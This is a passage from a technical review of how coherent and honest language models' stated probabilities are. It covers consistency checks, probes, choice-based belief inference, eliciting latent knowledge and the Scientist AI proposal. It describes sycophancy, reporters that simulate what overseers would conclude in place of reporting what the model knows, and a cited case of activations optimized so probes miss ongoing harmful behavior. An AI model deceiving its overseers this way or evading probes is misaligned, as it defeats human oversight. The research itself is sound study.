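In further tests with GPT-OSS-120B, adding the note "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts less coherent, as did a note about having had coffee that morning. Notes expressing optimism about the stock, or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, had the largest effects. Averaging the answers over five runs barely helped, because 95% of them were identical in every run. But when the model saw all 14 questions together, the profit fell almost to zero. A model can evidently make its answers fit one another when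 it sees the questions together, so asking them that way is a poor test of whether it would answer consistently in separate conversations.

The researchers also asked about returns two, five and ten years after the original dates, and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. They could calculate these profits immediately, but they can't calculate a Brier score until the returns are known.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies a related test to classifiers. It checks whether their probabilities agree across a fixed hierarchy of labels and relates disagreements to accuracy and calibration.

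Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking small groups of statements for coherence is feasible, but that checking a large set with arbitrary logical relations is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A model that passes on every small group may still contradict itself across a larger one.

### Making judgments coherent

If a set of judgments is incoherent, we can replace it with the nearest coherent set. Suppose an engineer gives the three faults probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.5. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 0.233, 0.333 and 0.433.

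| True fault | Brier penalty before | Brier penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.970 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.770 | 0.687 |
| C | 0.570 | 0.487 |

The penalty falls by 0.083 whichever fault is present. This follows from a general theorem that moving to the nearest coherent set of probabilities lowers the total Brier penalty in every possible case. Dragonevskiy extends the theorem to partial checks. The guaranteed improvement may be small compared with the error that remains.

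An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, published in 2018, compared this kind of repair with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that intelligence agencies teach. Analysts using ACH list the explanations, rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation on a scale from −2 to 2, and add up only the negative ratings. An explanation that four findings strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2, so it ranks below an explanation with no strong support and one mild contradiction, which scores −1. Dhami et al. (2019) add that ACH can depart from Bayes' theorem when the prior probabilities are far from equal.

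The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Half of the analysts had just learned ACH and had to use it, while the others worked as they liked. The researchers compared the answers with Bayesian posteriors of 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31, which they calculated by treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe.

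ACH didn't improve the probabilities. The four should have summed to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without it. The average error per probability was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of 25. ACH users did rate the usefulness of the characteristics much more accurately.

Making the judgments coherent and averaging them helped considerably.

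| Probabilities for the four tribes | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, made coherent | 0.21 |
| Analysts' judgments | 0.23 |
| Analysts' judgments, made coherent | 0.15 |
| Analysts' judgments, made coherent and averaged over all 50 | 0.09 |
| Population shares, ignoring all 12 characteristics | 0.095 |

The last row follows from the published figures. Two corrections together removed 61% of the analysts' error, but the corrected estimates were only about as accurate as the population shares the analysts had been given. Random numbers also became much more accurate when the researchers made them coherent, which means that much of the gain requires no knowledge. Averaging did draw on some of the analysts' knowledge, because larger groups ranked the four tribes more accurately and random numbers showed no such improvement. Giving more weight to the more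 coherent analysts brought no further gain.

### Coherent and wrong throughout

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible cases would produce all of them, even if that distribution has nothing to do with the truth. Suppose the machine has fault C, but a model is certain of fault A. It forecasts an alarm with probability 0.2, which is correct for fault A. After the alarm it is still certain of A, as Bayes' rule requires when the prior is 1. Its direct answers match its averages, its expected later belief equals its present one, and no trader can make a guaranteed profit from it, even though it gives the true explanation a probability of zero.

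Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Less extreme errors also pass consistency checks, such as when a model accepts a popular myth and everything that follows from it.

A failed check proves that at least one number is wrong, and the size of the gap sets a minimum for the error. If a model's direct answer about the cooled machine is 0.35 and its average is 0.22, they differ by 0.13, so at least one is off by at least 0.065. Passing a check doesn't limit how large the error could be. In the studies by Potash and by Andrews and Sarkar, more coherent answers were usually more accurate, but nobody had trained those models to pass these tests, and the pattern might not hold after such training.

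### Coherence as a training target

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalizes a contradiction between two of them. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should also train models on the relations between answers. They link the lack of such training to several familiar faults, including sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion.

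Dragonevskiy proves that learning to imitate text perfectly can make a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose half of the training texts attribute a government's fall to a bank run and half deny it, and that 70% of the formal texts but only 30% of the informal ones attribute it to the bank run. A perfect imitator gives the explanation a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. If a ticket pays 1 when the explanation is true, a trader who sells one to the model at 0.7 and buys one from it at 0.3 gains 0.4 whatever the cause was. More data of the same kind would not help, since both probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. The Scientist AI proposal is meant to avoid this by separating what a source wrote from whether it is true.

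However, a training target based only on coherence has easy solutions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the general approach as making a model's outputs agree across related inputs without labeled answers. A model that always gives the same output does this perfectly. Answering 0.5 to every statement and to its negation passes the negation test. Giving each of the three faults a probability of one third, and the alarm a probability of 0.5 under each fault, passes the total-probability test. Certainty in one explanation passes every test, as in the example of fault A. A model that never changes its probabilities even gets a perfect Martingale score of exactly zero, although the score is meant to detect stubbornness.

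Dragonevskiy's experiments produced two of these outcomes. He trained small language models against a program that searched for profitable bets. Training cut the profit from bets on statements and their negations to about a hundredth of its original level, and the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern absent from the training. But half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters had a measured incoherence close to zero, but it was also almost completely certain on most items, so part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence. Dragonevskiy states that the training does not correct factual errors.

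Kim and colleagues trained models to make their early answers match the distribution their later answers settled on. This sharply reduced the drift but didn't reliably improve calibration. The table shows the calibration error after training for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, with one or five of the model's own earlier answers in the prompt.

| Questions | Ordinary single answer | Trained, one earlier answer | Trained, five earlier answers |
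|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.157 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.067 |

On two of the three sets, calibration with one earlier answer was worse than without any training. Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct.

Training on coherence alone may still work when a model starts from mostly accurate beliefs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests that making such a model more coherent resembles training it on its earlier data with a penalty for complexity, because the model already encodes those data, but this equivalence is a conjecture. Even if it holds, there is little reason to expect improvement where the earlier data were mostly wrong, because a model can remove a contradiction by changing its correct answer to match its mistaken one. Pres and colleagues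 cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

They recommend combining any consistency target with a loss based on real data or rewards, to rule out trivial solutions. He and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for their score, which is to train a model to lower it and check whether the Brier score falls too. Both safeguards need questions with known answers. When nobody can observe the cause, those questions must be about something else, and skill at judging one kind of hypothesis may not carry over to another.

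## Whether a stated probability is the model's own belief

Consistency tests compare a model's answers with one another, so a model could pass them all even if it internally represented probabilities quite different from the ones it stated. Whether its answers would then be dishonest depends on the definition of honesty.

### Two senses of honesty

Bengio and colleagues call a posterior honest if it follows from the prior and the evidence and does not depend on the effects of reporting it. In everyday speech, an honest report is a faithful one, which matches what the speaker believes. A stated probability can be honest in either sense without being honest in the other.

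Suppose a language model sends the alarm signal and the engineer's priors and likelihoods to a calculator, then prints the resulting probability of 0.390 for fault C. This is the correct posterior given those inputs. But the model has also read many repair forums where people blame fault C for every alarm. Its internal activity represents fault C as 70% likely, and it orders spare parts based on that probability. The printed number is therefore not a faithful report of the model's belief.

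Suppose a manufacturer trains a second model by rewarding answers that please customers, who dislike hearing about fault C because it is expensive to repair. The training lowers the model's internal probability of fault C to 0.15, and the model prints 0.15. The printed number is faithful to the internal one, but it isn't an honest posterior, because customers' reactions to the answers shaped it.

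An owner choosing a spare part mainly needs a posterior that accurately reflects the evidence. Whether the stated probability matches the model's own belief becomes important when the model has better evidence or understanding than its users, because its belief may then be the best estimate available.

Friedl and colleagues count a model as honest if it names the answer to which it gives the highest probability. This is a weaker requirement than reporting that probability faithfully. "Fault C" would be honest whether the model gave that fault 0.390 or 0.99, although the owner might act differently in the two cases.

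Researchers also disagree about what a model's belief is, and their methods for reading one differ accordingly. Many look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead test a philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it does.

| Method | What a researcher does for fault C | What the result directly measures |
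|---|---|---|
| Asking in words | Requests a probability | The number the model writes when asked |
| Token probabilities | Calculates how probable the model makes each possible answer | Which wording is likely to follow the prompt |
| Likelihood contrast | Compares how probable "the machine has fault C" is in a text of true statements and in a text of false ones | Which kind of text the statement fits better |
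| Probing | Trains a small classifier on the activations | Information that the classifier can extract |
| Choices | Asks for decisions with different stakes | The probability that best explains the decisions |

### Printed numbers and phrase probabilities

A probability that a model states in its output is easy to get, but it is generated text. Dixon (2026) notes in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that it may reflect rounding or instruction-following habits, and instead starts from the probabilities the model assigns to whole phrases.

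In his medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. The model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most probable phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60. Calibration, fitted on cases with known posteriors, is still needed to convert this total into a posterior, and might turn 0.60 into 0.51.

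Dixon tested the method with two language models, on market reports compiled from Federal Reserve data and on simulations with exact posteriors. Phrase probabilities gave better results than printed numbers. The phrase probabilities recovered the posteriors of new cases and stayed largely stable when the wording changed, but they still depended on the order of the evidence.

A companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), examines when this recovery is possible. If two posteriors lead to the same phrase probabilities, no amount of data can distinguish them, as with the faults that gave the same alarm forecast. Some services reveal only part of the phrase distribution. If one returns 0.55 for urgent phrases and 0.35 for routine ones, the missing 0.10 could belong to either, so the urgent total could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

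Dixon aims for an honest posterior and does not claim to reach the model's "true belief". When calibration changes a stated probability from 0.60 to 0.51, it corrects the model's output toward an independent standard. Learning this correction requires cases with known posteriors.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether conclusions followed from stated premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its written answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

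The researchers then calculated the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it favored YES in every case. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect because it centered the margins on the original cutoff.

The token probabilities therefore ranked the conclusions well, but using them without adjusting the cutoff would have classified nearly every conclusion as valid. Villuri and colleagues could find the right cutoff from labeled cases or use the median margin, which works when half of the conclusions are valid. Neither option is available for causes that nobody has observed.

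### Contrasting likelihoods

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, apply Bayes' rule to a model's probabilities for a claim's wording. They calculate the probability of the same claim y after a prompt that introduces factual statements, q₁(y), and after one that introduces false statements, q₀(y). Then

log-odds that y is true = ln q₁(y) − ln q₀(y) + ln(prior odds)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both probabilities equally, such as rare words. If the prior is right and the errors in the two log-probabilities each have a standard deviation of 1, the paper's upper bound on the calibration error is 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

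In practice, the researchers divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the claim, which has a large effect on the resulting probability. Suppose a claim of ten tokens has an average log-probability of −2.1 per token after the factual prompt and −2.4 after the false one. With even prior odds, the difference of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.57. Without the division, the difference is 3, which gives 0.95. Srey and colleagues describe the normalized scores as approximations of the posterior.

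The tests used 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters and 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The table compares the contrast with another method, which is to ask a model whether a claim is true and compare its probabilities for "True" and "False".

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" against "False", all languages | 0.269 | 0.206 | 0.694 |
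| Likelihood contrast, all languages | 0.241 | 0.115 | 0.689 |
| Likelihood contrast, English | 0.231 | 0.158 | 0.778 |
| Likelihood contrast, Hindi | 0.248 | 0.060 | 0.581 |

The contrast is better calibrated, but its Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. In Hindi, its calibration error is low mostly because its answers are close to 0.5, which gives little information about which claims are true. The result also depends on the prior. When the share of false claims varied from 10% to 90% but the assumed odds stayed even, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. Using the correct prior reduced it to as little as 0.04.

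One model with 4 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.879 on statements in English and 0.570 on the same statements in Hindi, so its apparent belief in a claim depended on the language. Training its Hindi contrasts to match its English ones raised its Hindi AUROC to 0.705 without any Hindi labels.

For disputed explanations, the contrast's main weakness is probably that it reflects how people write. If many texts present a popular myth as fact, the myth's wording will be more probable after the factual prompt, even if the model contains better evidence against it.

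### Probing internal activations

A probe might find such evidence even when the evidence doesn't affect the output. Villuri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their model's activations and tested it on kinds of logical argument it had not seen.

| Measure | Model with 0.6 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free written answers | 50.0% | 84.8% |
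| Accuracy when the model could only choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 |

The probe did better than the margin, but the difference was small in the larger model. Most of the knowledge that the written answers did not show was in the output probabilities. The larger model's written answers did worse than its forced choices partly because 113 of the 1,200 written answers contained neither YES nor NO.

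In a second task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so both were barely better than chance. On short paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. Comparing a probe with the margin can therefore help to show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but distorts it in its output.

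Probes can also mislead. Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text predicted whether models' free-form answers were correct at least as well as probes did, so a probe that succeeds on such answers need not be detecting anything beyond the text. Even when a probe extracts information that is not in the text, the model may not use it in its decisions. A probe trained on people's judgments may learn to predict those judgments rather than the truth.

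*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid truth labels by adapting a test for concealed information. The test identifies which answer the model recognizes by comparing the model's internal responses to the correct option and to the distractors. But the paper also cites researchers who optimized a model's activations until probes detected none of its harmful behavior, even though the behavior continued. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports the more favorable result that truth probes generalize reasonably well with limited supervision.

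### Inferring a belief from choices

Choices can reveal a belief without access to the network. Suppose the owner gains 2 from replacing the part behind fault C if the fault is C, and loses 1 otherwise. An engineer who maximizes expected gain replaces the part if her probability of fault C is above 1/3. If the gain is 1 instead of 2, she needs a probability above 1/2. If she replaces the part in the first case but not in the second, her probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, which is consistent with the posterior of 0.390.

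Smolin and Wilder applied this idea to nine language models in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher average result. They used 500 cases per domain and asked 16 questions about each, three for a probability in some form and 13 for a decision. Most of the decisions came in equivalent versions, such as a threshold of 1/3, a bet that wins 2 or loses 1, and a missed case that counts as twice as bad as a false alarm.

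Their statistical model gives each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b depend on the question and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

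For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for kinds of decisions and domains that the researchers had not used to fit the statistical model. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

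These results also support asking the model directly for its probability. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This doesn't contradict Dixon's result, because a stated probability can predict a model's behavior well and still be far from the correct posterior.

The scale of z is less certain than its ranking of cases. Smolin and Wilder set the scale so that the printed probability equals z on average. A model that systematically printed numbers above its real beliefs would therefore look like one that printed its real beliefs but required too high a probability before acting. The stated thresholds were also low (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%), so a model that followed them exactly would make the same 12 decisions at a belief of 0.4 as at 0.9, and only one other decision could distinguish the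 two beliefs.

A model's belief can also change while it reasons. The researchers had two models write five separate chains of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the chains. "The model's belief" may therefore mean what the model believes in one conversation rather than what the network believes in general.

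The method does not require the true answer, so it could be used for explanations that nobody can check. But it finds the belief that a model acts on when answering the questions it is asked, and a model that consistently acted on an explanation it did not believe would be as predictable as a sincere one.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could train a model to report what it knows when they cannot check the answer. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The problem rests on the following premises:

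1. To predict the camera image accurately, the model must represent some facts that the image does not show, such as the tampering.
2. People can give reliable answers only about situations that they understand.
3. Developers use those answers to train a reporter, the part of the model that answers questions. The reporter could become a direct translator, which converts the model's knowledge into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations.
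4. Wherever people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss.
5. Where people would be fooled, the translator reports the tampering, while the simulator says that the diamond is safe.

It follows that the training loss cannot determine which of the two the developers will get.

Suppose a model can interpret vibration data that no engineer understands, and developers train it on machines that a mechanic has opened. One reporter, the translator, gives the probability that the machine has fault C. Another, the simulator, gives the probability that the staff will write "C" in the log. The mechanic writes down what he finds, so both reporters receive the same penalty on every opened machine. On a sealed machine, the technician writes "C" after every alarm. If the vibration data make fault C only 5% likely after an alarm, the translator reports 0.05 and the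 simulator reports 1.

The argument shows only that training could produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the model has already inferred what is happening. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject this one because it might produce a simulator. The first premise can also be partly false, because a model may predict well using concepts with no clear counterpart in human language.

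Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that maximizes its training score in all conditions will simulate the evaluator. The technician's verdicts on sealed machines would have this effect if developers used them as labels. They also prove that a method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models may still produce the simulator, even if the evaluator is always right during training but errs elsewhere. This second result does not rule out methods that do favor some of these models over others, for instance by using information about their internal workings.

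A suitable preference is hard to find. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the model has more information than a person and its honest answers should depend on more details. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers. After an alarm, the reporter could draw fault A, B or C with the engineer's probabilities of 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390. Its answers would vary with the internal state without revealing anything the model had learned from the vibration data.

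Explanations are an especially hard case because there may be no verified answers to train on. Someone can eventually enter the vault and look for the diamond, but nobody can check why a government fell. Developers would have to train on other kinds of questions and hope that honesty carries over, or use historians' conclusions as labels. If historians make predictable mistakes, training on their conclusions rewards the model for simulating historians instead of reporting its own belief. Simulation is also probably easy to learn, because the training text contains many human accounts of such events. No later observation would show whether the model was reporting its own belief or simulating people.

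### Probes trained without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "the machine has fault C" and "the machine does not have fault C". If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its loss in a later, symmetric version is

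(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + [min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty, because otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

| Probability of fault C | Probability of no fault C | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The formula penalizes a faithful report of 0.39 much more than a report of certainty, so the method is unsuitable for reading intermediate probabilities. The loss is also the same if true and false are swapped, so something else has to determine which side of the probe means "true".

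Critics have questioned whether the probe finds truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that CCS could instead detect whether a statement agreed with a character described in the prompt. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. With activations taken at the answer, average accuracy ranged from 100% for comparisons to 54% for one set of questions about whether one text implies another. Removing the second term lowered accuracy on the comparisons to 66%. They found that this term pulls the probe toward the directions in which the activations vary most, which helps only when truth is the most prominent difference between the statements.

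They also rewrote the search as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. The new version had similar accuracy and no longer depended on the starting point. Its results also indicated that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose paired statements differed in more than one way.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including prompts and probes trained on easier questions with known answers. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

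The result for political statements is more relevant to disputed causes. With a prompt about whether statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than the facts. A probe applied to accounts of why a government fell might likewise separate left-wing accounts from right-wing ones.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no factual answer. Ideally, a method would give the political judgments intermediate scores, but every method was about as confident on them as on the mathematics problems. The researchers concede that this mixture was unrealistic. Combining several probes, or adding labeled easy questions to the training, helped only in some cases.

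*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for labels that are logically consistent and predict one another. Canavan and colleagues report that, on small training sets, these labels can work as well as correct ones. But the method did no better than guessing when the correct labels depended on the researchers' secret preference for poems that mentioned the sun, a standard the model had no reason to use. Methods that don't use labeled data can recover a distinction only if it is already prominent in the model, and their failures may go unnoticed when nobody has the right answers.

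### LawZero's partial reply

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI would have to put much of its hidden knowledge into words, because the latent claims the Explainer states affect its answers.

In the maintenance-log example, the probabilities attached to the claim that the technician had inspected the machine implied an answer of 0.46 for fault C. If the Predictor answered 0.05 instead, its probabilities would be inconsistent, and the training objective would penalize them. Changing the stated probabilities to fit an answer of 0.05 would normally make the model explain the records less well. Training should therefore discourage explanations that are plausible but irrelevant.

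Requiring coherence is stricter than asking a model to explain itself after it has answered. But a human simulator can be coherent if it consistently treats "the machine has fault C" as meaning "the staff would conclude that the machine has fault C". Only its fit to the data could then show that it is simulating the staff.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to the Scientist AI. However, the second theorem assumes that training favors neither an honest model nor a simulator, so it would not apply to an objective that met LawZero's requirements.

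Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not fully solved. Some internal representations might be impossible to put into words and so never appear in an explanation. A hidden process could also produce generally coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that their safety bound already covers such distortions, so it does not depend on a complete solution.

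In the 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described a more limited goal. The model may answer "unknown" even when it has relevant information, but with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be reliable. For an uncertain cause, a user could ask whether the cause's posterior probability lies in a given range. The model could still answer "unknown" despite having relevant information, and the user would learn only that it had not committed to an answer.

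He also said he could not completely rule out that the latent statements would drift in meaning during training. He suggested checking whether the system understands them as an ordinary language model would. This check could reveal some unusual interpretations, but an ordinary model learns from what people write, so a human simulator might pass it.
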